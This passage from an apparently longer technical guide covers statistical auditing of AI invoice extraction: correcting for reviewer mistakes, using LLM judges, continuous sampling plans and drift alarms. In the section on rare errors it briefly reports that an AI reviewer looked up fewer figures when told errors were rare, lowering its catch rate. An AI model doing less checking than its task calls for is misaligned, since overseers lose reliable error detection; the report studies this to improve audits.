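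A stratified audit sample can also supply labels, but the binomial test requires every output above the cut-off to have had the same chance of selection. In the sample of 691 high-score and 309 low-score invoices, that is true for any cut-off within the high-score band. A lower cut-off would mix invoices with different chances of selection, so the company would have to test the two bands separately.

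Once the cut-off is in use, the company must keep checking random outputs from the accepted tier to know whether the limit still holds. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an anytime-valid bound on selective risk that uses only outputs drawn at random from a recent time window, so old labels drop out of the calculation as the inputs change.

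## Allowing for mistakes by human reviewers and automatic judges

Every bound and plan so far has assumed that the inspector's verdict is right. In practice, reviewers miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. Let c be the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. If the true error rate is p, then:

flagged share = c × p + f × (1 − p)

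These are the results for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices:

| True error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 1.00% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 0.98% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 8.00% | 0.90% | 8.9% |

Missed errors and false alarms cancel out at a true error rate of about 4.8%. The audit overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. At a true rate of 0.2%, about six in seven flagged invoices contain no error. The mistakes also make changes in the error rate look smaller, so a fivefold increase from 2% to 10% looks like little more than a threefold one.

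### Working back to the true rate

The flagged share can also be written as f + (c − f) × p. Subtracting f and dividing by c − f gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true error rate = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

If the reviewer flags 26 of 1,000 invoices, the estimate is (0.026 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 2.0%.

Dividing by 0.79 also magnifies the chance variation in the sample, and the company has to estimate c and f, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate:

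variance = [ r(1 − r) / n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / m0 + p² × c(1 − c) / m1 ] / (c − f)²

Here r is the flagged share among n checked outputs. The company has measured f on m0 outputs known to be correct and c on m1 known to be wrong. Suppose m0 is 500 and m1 is 100:

| Evidence from 1,000 checks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 errors, perfect reviewers | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| 26 flags, c and f known exactly | 0.8% to 3.3% |
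| 26 flags, c and f estimated | 0.4% to 3.7% |
| 16 flags confirmed by a second look, c estimated | 1.0% to 3.0% |

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds about 30 times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the catch rate, because nearly all the invoices are correct. The remedy in the last row takes little extra work. A second person re-examines only the 26 flagged invoices and clears the false alarms, and the company then divides the number of confirmed errors by c.

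The same mistakes distort a stratified audit. In the earlier example, 1% of high-score invoices and 20% of low-score ones were wrong. With this reviewer, those rates would appear to be 1.8% and 16.8%, and the low-score invoices would appear to contain 51% of all errors instead of 69%. Choi and colleagues show that the correction can be applied to each band separately if reviewers are equally reliable in every band. They also point out that checking more outputs does not reduce the uncertainty in c and f. If nobody has measured the reviewers' accuracy, one verdict per output is generally not enough to determine the true error rate.

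### What reviewers' mistakes do to an acceptance plan

Under the company's plan, a reviewer checks 913 invoices from each batch, and the company accepts the batch if the reviewer flags no more than four. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 1% of correct invoices would raise about nine false alarms per sample. The company would then accept only 2% of batches with an acceptable error rate of 0.2%, instead of 96%.

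With a second look at every flag, only the missed errors remain, and these make the plan too lenient. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a batch with 1% errors looks like one with 0.8%, and its chance of acceptance rises from 5% to 15%. Restoring the original protection requires about 1,140 checks. In the zero-error rule, c × p replaces p:

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − c × p)

For a 1% error rate, the company now needs 373 clean invoices instead of 299. Even full inspection of a rejected batch leaves a fifth of the errors in place.

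### How many errors people catch

An 80% catch rate is realistic for careful professionals. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists read 200 reports seeded with common errors, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%.

People can do much worse when they check an AI system's judgments. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts rate 12 teaching videos, then showed them an AI system's scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores, each by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The researchers excluded eight of the altered scores from the analysis because the videos alone did not clearly show them to be wrong. The experts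 caught 44% of the other 26 and objected to 10% of the sound scores. At those rates, reviewers would report an error rate of nearly 11% when the true rate was 2%. Teaching quality is far more subjective than an invoice total, so invoice reviewers should do better.

Seeing a wrong answer first can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards a model's suggestions,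 but left open whether experts would be less influenced. The radiologists' results suggest that experience reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

People who commit to an answer first seem harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw AI advice. Members of the public switched to wrong advice that contradicted them in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The experts in the teaching study, who had also rated the videos first, rarely changed their ratings. These tasks differ too much from mammography for these results to measure the benefit of judging first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says over-reliance on automation varies with the task, the interface and accountability.

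*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. In it, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures, presented as AI extractions, against tables in company reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else measured, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. An accounts department could therefore let reviewers flag a field with one click and have someone else enter the correction.

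### When errors are rare

Reviewers also become less likely to report errors when they rarely see them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

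Taking a majority vote made this worse. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability c, the majority catches it with probability:

c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

If three reviewers each catch a share c of errors and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches less than c whenever c is below one half. For c = 48.9%, it catches 48.4%. A better rule is to send an invoice for a second look if any reviewer flags it. With the same catch rate and independent misses, two reviewers would catch 74% of errors under this rule.

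Errors on invoices, at 2%, are rarer than the cancerous cells were. But comparing a printed number with a stored one requires less judgment than classifying a cell, so the 51% figure may not apply to invoices.

AI reviewers can also check less when they expect fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written briefs against company accounts and looked up fewer figures when the stated error rate was lower. In a separate test that fixed the number of lookups, it caught 32% of seeded errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

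### Blind review, second reviewers and planted errors

In a blind review, the reviewer types in the total from the original invoice, and software compares it with the model's value. This takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding the model's labels from two annotators increased their time by about 50% and slightly lowered agreement. The researchers went back to showing the labels, which was a reasonable way to save time, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when both annotators have seen the same suggestion.

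The extra time can be worth it. If each check takes 50% longer, the company can make about 667 checks a month instead of 1,000. If blind reviewers catch 80% of errors and the others catch 45%, as the most experienced radiologists did, the blind reviewers would find about 11 errors a month and the others about nine.

A compromise is to show reviewers the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that worked this way and had an expert settle the disagreements. The model's answers revealed some labels that people had overlooked, so showing them afterwards can help catch missed errors without influencing the first verdict.

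Two blind reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if their misses are independent. The overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate the total number of errors. If each finds 16 errors and 13 are the same, the estimated total is 16 × 16 / 13, or about 20. This estimate is too low when some errors are hard for both reviewers to catch.

But double review halves the number of invoices the company can check. If the company rechecks the flags and knows the catch rates, 500 double-reviewed invoices give a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 1,000 reviewed once. The company would do better to review most invoices once and measure the catch rate separately.

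Planting errors is the most efficient way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. At a 2% error rate, a double review of 200 invoices would include only about four real errors, too few to estimate this catch rate. If the company instead plants 100 errors among the 1,000 invoices and reviewers catch 80, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 71% to 87%. The altered copies containing the planted errors must look like ordinary work, stay out of the payment system and not count towards the estimated error rate.

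Planting errors also raises their share of the reviewers' work from 2% to about 11%. Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a live medical labelling platform. Reviewers saw a mix of known-answer images, on which they got feedback, and unlabelled images, 20% of which were cancerous. Raising the cancerous share of the known-answer images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the unlabelled ones. Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

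The measured catch rate depends on which errors the company plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Each AI reviewer caught between 30 and 71 of them, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an automatic checker caught 66.7% of planted mistakes in formulas but 53.8% of those in cross-references. A company that plants only altered totals will learn little about how well its reviewers notice a missing credit note.

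### When a second model can stand in for people

A second model, usually called a judge, could mark all 100,000 invoices right or wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction works for a judge too, but people still have to label some outputs to measure its catch rate and false-alarm rate. The judge saves human work only if measuring it takes fewer labels than measuring the error rate directly. Choi and colleagues compare the two with a ratio:

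label efficiency = p(1 − p)(c − f)² / [ p√(c(1 − c)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) ]²

A value of 2 means the judge route needs half as many human labels for the same precision, and 0.5 means it needs twice as many. The formula applies when the judge's verdicts are unlimited and people divide their labels between right and wrong outputs in the best proportion.

Choi and colleagues had eight models each judge the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. They collected 413,562 valid judgments on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions. Only six pairs had an efficiency above 1 on that set, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images.

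The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% of verdicts correct and an efficiency of 1.45. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were correct but its efficiency was only 0.25, so an audit using its verdicts would need four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy of 84% is only slightly better than the 80.5% a judge would get by accepting every answer, which would provide no information, because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. Together with an efficiency of 0.25, the 84% implies that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted more than half of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. For example, a judge that accepts 94% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones would match both figures. Its catch rate would be 42% and its false-alarm rate 6%, so the correction would divide by their difference, only 0.36.

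A judge must be more accurate when errors are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs must be correct at least 85% of the time to beat a direct audit if half the outputs are wrong, and more than 98% of the time if 2% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another public test set.

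Running the judge also costs money, so it saves money only if human labels are expensive enough. For the six efficient pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated break-even prices of $0.09 to $21.55 per human label. Five of the six were below the $5 that a check costs in the invoice example. But these figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong outputs to test the judge on. At an error rate of 2%, people would have to check about 5,000 invoices to find 100 real errors.

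### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The Rogan-Gladen route uses human labels only to measure the judge, although a random sample of labels is also direct evidence about the error rate. Prediction-powered inference uses both. The judge marks every output, people label a random sample, and the company corrects the judge's average by the error measured in that sample:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate in sample − human rate in sample)

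Suppose the judge flags 3.8% of all invoices. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 39 and human reviewers find 20 errors, so the judge's rate is 1.9 points too high in the sample. Subtracting 1.9 points from 3.8% gives a corrected estimate of 1.9%. If the human labels are correct, this estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a tuned version that gives the judge a weight, λ:

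estimated error rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. They prove that even the original method has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For a judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct invoices, the methods compare as follows at a true error rate of 2%:

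| Use of 1,000 human labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the judge | 0.53 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.47 |
| Human labels only | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.48) | 0.34 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged invoices, Neyman allocation | 0.20 |

So the finding that only six pairs were efficient applies to one way of using a judge. With the best λ, even the judge that accepts 58% of wrong answers would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 18%.

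The last row uses the judge's verdict to split the invoices into two strata. People check 300 of the 3,760 flagged invoices and 700 of the rest, which is as precise as 5,000 simple random checks. But those 700 will contain only one or two errors on average, and none 23% of the time, so the company should use an exact bound for that stratum. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used an LLM judge's labels as strata to measure its agreement with people on search results. This needed up to 85% fewer human checks than simple random sampling. The labels predicted the judge's mistakes better than its token probabilities did.

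### How many human reviews a judge still needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a sample-size formula. Let n* be the number of human reviews that the company would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge rates, and ρ the correlation between human ratings and those predicted from the judge's. The number of human reviews needed is then:

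n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N / n* − ρ²)

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the company needs 65 human reviews if the judge rates 2,000 outputs. If the judge rates more, the company needs fewer human reviews, but never fewer than n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

High agreement does not guarantee a high ρ². The judge in the table above agrees with perfect reviewers on 97.8% of invoices, but its ρ² is only 0.42, so the company would still need about 580 human reviews with the judge to match 1,000 without it.

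Kim also shows that a company can save human reviews by reviewing more outputs of the types for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The saving was up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These figures come from calculations, not live audits, and assume that human ratings are correct. The company also needs to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, it will plan too few reviews.

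Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. They found even smaller savings in experiments. A company that already uses the best available model for extraction should therefore not expect a judge to replace most of its random checks.

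### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

If the extraction model reads a smudged 7 as a 1 and the judge does too, the judge will accept the wrong total. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

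Adding more judges and taking a majority vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so disagreement between models can still help people decide which outputs to check.

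Planted errors can hide this weakness. A judge may catch 95% of random alterations but only 50% of the extraction model's real mistakes, which tend to look plausible to other models too. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a true error rate of 2%, the judge would flag 1.98% of invoices. If the company used the 95% from planted errors in the Rogan-Gladen formula, it would report an error rate of 1.0%, half the true figure. Using a random sample of real outputs, labelled by people, avoids this error.

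Catch rates measured on another model's mistakes are also unreliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured c − f for the same judge on two models' answers to biology questions and found 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one such comparison, using the same rates for both models made the less accurate one appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting c − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any corrected result.

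Old labels cause a different problem for each method. Suppose the labeled sample comes from a month with 2% errors, and the error rate then rises to 10% while the judge's catch and false-alarm rates stay at 90% and 2%. The judge then flags 10.8% of invoices. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 10%, the original prediction-powered method gives 9.0%, and the version tuned on the old sample gives 5.4%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but it works only if the judge's two rates stay the same. If the company labels a fresh random sample every month, it can use the tuned method without that assumption.

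## Auditing a continuing stream as the model and its inputs change

An acceptance plan is used to accept or reject one finished batch, but a live system produces invoices continuously, and its error rate can rise halfway through a batch or the day after one passes. The company therefore needs rules for checking more invoices when errors appear and fewer after a run of good results.

### Dodge's continuous plan

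In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines whose output has no natural batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives its steps:

1. Check every output until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the outputs.
3. At the first error, return to step 1.

Inspectors correct every error they find. If a constant share p of outputs are errors, the average fraction inspected is:

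F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

outgoing error rate = p × (1 − F)

These formulas come from the average lengths of the two phases. Full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) outputs, and sampling lasts 1 / (f × p). Suppose i is 100, f is 5% and 1% of invoices are wrong. The inspector checks about 173 invoices in a row, then 100 of the next 2,000. That is 273 of 2,173 invoices, or 12.6%.

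| True error rate | Share inspected | Outgoing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The outgoing rate peaks at about 1.5%, which is this plan's average outgoing quality limit. The formulas describe a long run, but in simulations by Mayureesawan they were very good approximations for runs of 2,000 items or more.

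The plan needs reviewers who can take on fifteen times their usual workload without notice. At a 5% error rate, a spell of full inspection lasts about 3,400 invoices on average, more than three months' work for the company's staff. Later invoices have to wait, and if the company releases them unchecked, the table no longer applies. According to Hryniewicz, the US military standard MIL-STD-1235C capped each spell of full inspection. When inspectors reached the cap, they suspended inspection until someone took corrective action.

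The company could keep the same 1.5% limit with f at 0.5% and i at 208. This takes about 760 checks a month when 0.2% of invoices are wrong, which fits its budget, but about 3,900 when 1% are wrong. A guide to MIL-STD-1916 on Emilspec describes the reverse trade-off, in which a producer given a run of 116 can shorten it to 50 by sampling at a higher rate.

A low f also delays the first discovery of an error. If each error has a chance f of being sampled, an average of 1/f − 1 errors get through before the inspector finds one, whatever the error rate. That is 19 errors at f = 5% and 199 at f = 0.5%.

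The table's figures also hold only if reviewers never miss an error. If they catch only 80% of errors, they return to full inspection less often and still miss some errors during it. With 5% of invoices wrong, the outgoing error rate becomes about 2.0% instead of 0.5%. False alarms cause needless work. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of correct invoices and nobody rechecks the flags, they will inspect 12.6% of a stream with no errors.

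Dodge also assumed a stable process, with independent errors at a constant rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the outgoing error rate without this assumption, but the limit is different:

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For i = 100 and f = 5%, the worst-case limit is 15.8%, about ten times the original limit. In the worst case, every output is correct during full inspection and wrong during sampling. After 100 correct outputs, the inspector samples, on average, the 20th wrong one, so 19 of every 120 outputs leave as errors. Critics call this unrealistic because the error rate would have to change with the type of inspection. But clerks know which type is in use, and if they take more care during full inspection, the stream will behave a little like the worst case.

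Later versions of the plan change the response to a single error. In one, by Dodge and Mary Torrey, the inspector returns to full inspection only if a second error turns up within the next k checks, where k usually equals i. This avoids constant switching but reacts more slowly when quality suddenly drops, so in another version the inspector also checks the four outputs immediately after the first error.

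### Switching rules and skipped batches

The standards for batches adjust inspection in a similar way. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 standard, a buyer starts with normal inspection and switches as follows:

- From normal to tightened inspection when two of any five consecutive batches, or fewer, fail.
- From tightened back to normal when five batches in a row pass.
- From normal to reduced inspection when ten batches in a row pass with few enough errors in their combined samples, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.
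- From reduced back to normal when a batch fails, a sample has a borderline number of errors or production becomes irregular.

If five batches fail during a spell of tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches under the standard until the supplier improves the process. For batches of 100,000 and an AQL of 0.25%, the three levels compare like this:

| Inspection | Sample | Errors allowed | Accepts a batch with 0.25% errors | Accepts a batch with 1% errors |
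|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 3 | 96% | 26% |
| Tightened | 500 | 2 | 87% | 12% |
| Reduced | 200 | 3 | over 99% | 86% |

Under reduced inspection, a batch with two or three errors in its sample passes, but reduced inspection then ends. If 1% of a batch's outputs are errors, its sample has a 40% chance of containing fewer than two, in which case the batch passes and the next one also gets the smaller sample.

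Skip-lot sampling goes further and leaves some batches uninspected. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* notes that it is Dodge's continuous plan applied to batches instead of single items. The company inspects every batch until i in a row pass, and then inspects only a random fraction of them. If that fraction is one in four, a bad batch has a 75% chance of going out uninspected. Skipping makes sense in a factory where an inspector has to travel or set up equipment for each batch. When reviewers can open any invoice from their desks, the company would do better to spread the same number of checks across all its batches.

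These rules are slow if batches are large. With monthly batches, the company needs ten months to qualify for reduced inspection, and by then it may have replaced the model.

### When a good record should lapse

Reduced inspection uses past batches as evidence about the next one, which is reasonable only while the same process produces both. A new model version, a rewritten prompt or a new source of documents changes the process. Twelve good months with the old model are weak evidence about the new one. If the company stays on reduced inspection after an update that raises the error rate to 1%, it has an 86% chance of accepting the first bad batch.

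The company knows when it changes the model or prompt, so it can return to normal inspection, or to step 1 of the continuous plan, on that day. Suppliers usually give no warning when they redesign their invoices, so the company has to monitor the error rate to catch such changes.

### Watching the live error rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, turn the betting tests described earlier into an alarm. The inspector bets against the claim that the error rate has stayed at or below a limit a. After each check, wealth changes as follows:

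new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (z − a))

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, and λ is the stake, which the inspector sets before seeing the result. As before, reaching the target of 1 / d sets off the alarm. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most d, whatever else changes in the documents.

With a limit of 1% and a stake of 2.02, an error triples wealth and a correct invoice multiplies it by 0.98. If the true rate is 3% from the start, wealth reaches 20 after about 230 checks, or one week. But if the inspector has already made 1,000 checks at an error rate of 0.2%, wealth has shrunk to almost nothing, and the alarm takes about 1,600 checks, or seven weeks, after the rate jumps to 3%.

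Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the stake to zero while the recent error rate is below the limit and by calculating that rate from a sliding window of recent checks. They tested the method on three tasks with a 10% limit and a 10% false-alarm allowance, and compared it with an alarm that simply watches the average error rate. Each test monitored many cut-offs at once. The table gives the average number of checks between the true error rate passing 10% and the alarm, with one check per time step:

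| Task | Betting, all past checks | Betting, last 50 checks | Simple average, last 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting foreign images, more of them over time | 563 | 349 | 77 |
| Classifying land use in satellite photos | 262 | 239 | 101 |
| Predicting wear in a ship's turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 146 |

The simple average was faster but unreliable. With a window of 50, it exceeded the false-alarm allowance for 71% of the cut-offs in the first task, 6% in the second and 9% in the third, while the betting test never exceeded it. Only the last two tasks used changes that occurred naturally, and in all three the correct answer became known for every output. The invoice company learns the correct answer for one invoice in a hundred, so a delay of 349 checks would span about 35,000 invoices.

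Another remedy is to reset wealth to 1 before each bet if it has fallen below 1. A long good record then never delays the alarm, but the guarantee is weaker. If the alarm goes off when wealth reaches A, false alarms come at least A checks apart on average. With A set at 10,000, the company would average at least ten months between false alarms, and a jump to 3% errors would set off the alarm after about 700 checks.

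The error rate can rise while the confidence scores still work. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates the two problems for models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. To check the scores, the method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether they fell on the loans with high scores. In a test period starting in January 2016, the monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. The relationship between scores and outcomes weakened for the unchanged model, with an alarm in April 2018, and grew stronger for the retrained model, with an alarm in August 2019.

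The company can recalibrate its scores if only the level has changed, but it also has to reconsider its cut-off if the relationship has changed. A dip in one month's AUROC is poor evidence of a changed relationship, since Xu found that a fixed relationship could reproduce about 70% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUROC over the test period. The method needs at least five events a month, and a random sample of 1,000 invoices with a 0.2% error rate contains about two errors, so the company would have to combine several months.

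### Using free information about inputs

The company sees the supplier, layout and scan quality of every invoice as it arrives. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (November 2026), Cao asks whether such free information can speed up detection when labels are expensive.

Cao's monitor compares each block of inputs with the original data, and if a block looks different, reviewers label every output in the next one. The monitor raises an alarm only when the labels show that the error rate is above its limit. This matters because input changes of similar size can raise or lower the error rate. An income-prediction model trained on Californians had an error rate of 17.1% there. Inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

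Cao proves that a monitor that uses only past labels to decide which outputs to label faces an extra worst-case delay of about 1/b outputs in detecting a change, where b is the share it labels in normal times. The change may come just after the monitor has finished checking, and there is then no evidence of it until the next label. Using the inputs as well can remove that wait if they change along with the error rate.

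The main experiments used US census data, with 500 simulated runs per setting. These are the average delays for the income model, in outputs:

| What changed | Normal share labelled | Inputs trigger labelling | Past labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and error rate | 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | about the same as inputs alone |
| Inputs and error rate | 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long | about the same as inputs alone |
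| Error rate only | 1% | 136,060 | 4,906 | 9,614 |
| Error rate only | 0.2% | 193,622 | 18,957 | 41,934 |

The ranges cover three US states with higher error rates. In the last row, the input-triggered monitor missed the change in 458 of 500 runs. Cao stopped counting at 200,000 outputs, so that monitor's true average delay is longer than the reported one. The combined monitor is the safest choice for a company that doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

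The input-triggered monitor can require far too many labels, though, because its budget applies only while the inputs look normal. After the harmless change to data from DC, it required 99.8% of all labels. A harmless new invoice layout from a large supplier could have the same effect. Even when the alarm is justified, most of the outputs counted in the table's delays need labels. The company receives 2,000 invoices in less than half a working day but takes two months to check that many. It would need to cap the extra labels, and Cao's results don't show how much of the monitor's advantage would remain.

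### Choosing labels for a model update

An update is the only change the company can test before it happens, by running the old and new versions on the same invoices. Each invoice scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy.

Invoices on which the two versions agree don't affect the change in accuracy, so no one needs to check them. If the versions differ on 0.8% of invoices, accuracy can rise or fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. In a set of 25,000 invoices, that leaves 200 to check, and checking all of them gives the company the exact change for that set.

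When there are too many disagreements to check, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, also from November 2026, offer a method called SOLD. It uses betting tests to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a stated tolerance. Another model acts as judge and predicts each score m. SOLD draws one output at a time for a person to label, and each label gives an estimate of the change:

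estimate = average of m over all outputs + (true score − m) / r

Here r is the output's chance of selection compared with its chance under an equal draw. The company can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level.

Neyman allocation, the best split for a fixed number of checks, can do badly here because it rarely selects outputs on which the judge is confident. Suppose r is 0.2 and the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right, so m is 0.985. If only the old version is right, the second term of the estimate is −1.985 / 0.2, or about −10. The tester has to keep every bet small enough to survive such a result, even if it never happens, so wealth grows slowly. SOLD avoids this by making r at least proportional to how far the true score could fall below m.

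In simulations with 3,000 outputs and a tolerance of five percentage points, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. Equal draws without a judge needed 2.5 times as many, and equal draws corrected by the judge needed only 16% more. Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge was better. In the hardest case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743, while SOLD needed 518 with the better judge.

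Zhou, Xie and Liu also replayed real updates whose answers were already known. In eight comparisons using MMLU-Pro, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, and judge-corrected equal draws needed 36% more than SOLD. SOLD made no wrong decisions in these replays or in 16 comparisons of question-answering systems. An overconfident judge can undo much of this reduction in labels. In one simulated case, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels when it did not keep adjusting the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far.

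For most companies, equal draws with a judge's correction are probably good enough, and they are much easier to explain to an auditor. With either method, the company should count severe errors separately, because an update could increase them without changing overall accuracy.

### After a failed audit

When a batch fails its plan or a monitor raises an alarm, a second reviewer should first confirm the errors, which takes minutes. If the errors are real, the company should hold all unpaid invoices of the affected kind and list those already paid, so that staff can recover any overpayments.

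When a sample from a continuing stream contains an error, the company has to decide how far back to look. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, studied versions of Dodge's plan in which inspectors who find an error reject or fully inspect the whole segment it came from. At a 1% sampling rate, a segment is 100 invoices. But on average, 99 errors get through before the first one appears in the sample, many of them in earlier segments. The company can find the start of the problem by sampling stored invoices from earlier weeks. If 5% of a week's invoices are wrong, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

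To trace the cause, engineers can run the failed invoices through the previous model and prompt. If the old version reads them correctly, the update probably caused the errors. If both versions fail, the documents have probably changed, and comparing suppliers, layouts and scanners should help show how. Hryniewicz argues that a process that remains in full inspection should stop until someone finds and removes the cause, since checking everything only hides the fault.

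Reviewers should then check everything that shares the cause. If one supplier's new layout caused the errors, they should check every invoice in that layout and look for other suppliers that use the same billing software. They also need a random sample of the remaining invoices, because a search for one known fault will miss any others.

After the repair, the company should run all the held invoices through the new version and draw a fresh random sample from the results. The invoices that revealed the fault can't test the repair, because the engineers designed the repair around them. The sample should include invoices that were right before, since a prompt that fixes one layout can break another. If the sample passes the usual acceptance plan, the company can release the invoices. The repaired system is still a new process, so its audit starts again with normal inspection, a wealth of 1 and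 an untested cut-off.

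## What deployed document pipelines show

The most useful evidence about a sampling plan would come from a pipeline in daily use, where nobody knows the correct outputs in advance, but little of that evidence is public. The fullest records concern two US government systems that assign standard codes to free text, one for workplace injuries and one for medical articles. Both use more specialised models than the ones that read invoices today, so their error rates don't apply to invoice processing. But the agencies faced the same decisions as the invoice company, including which outputs to send to human reviewers and whether to check a random sample of the rest.

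### Setting thresholds for injury codes

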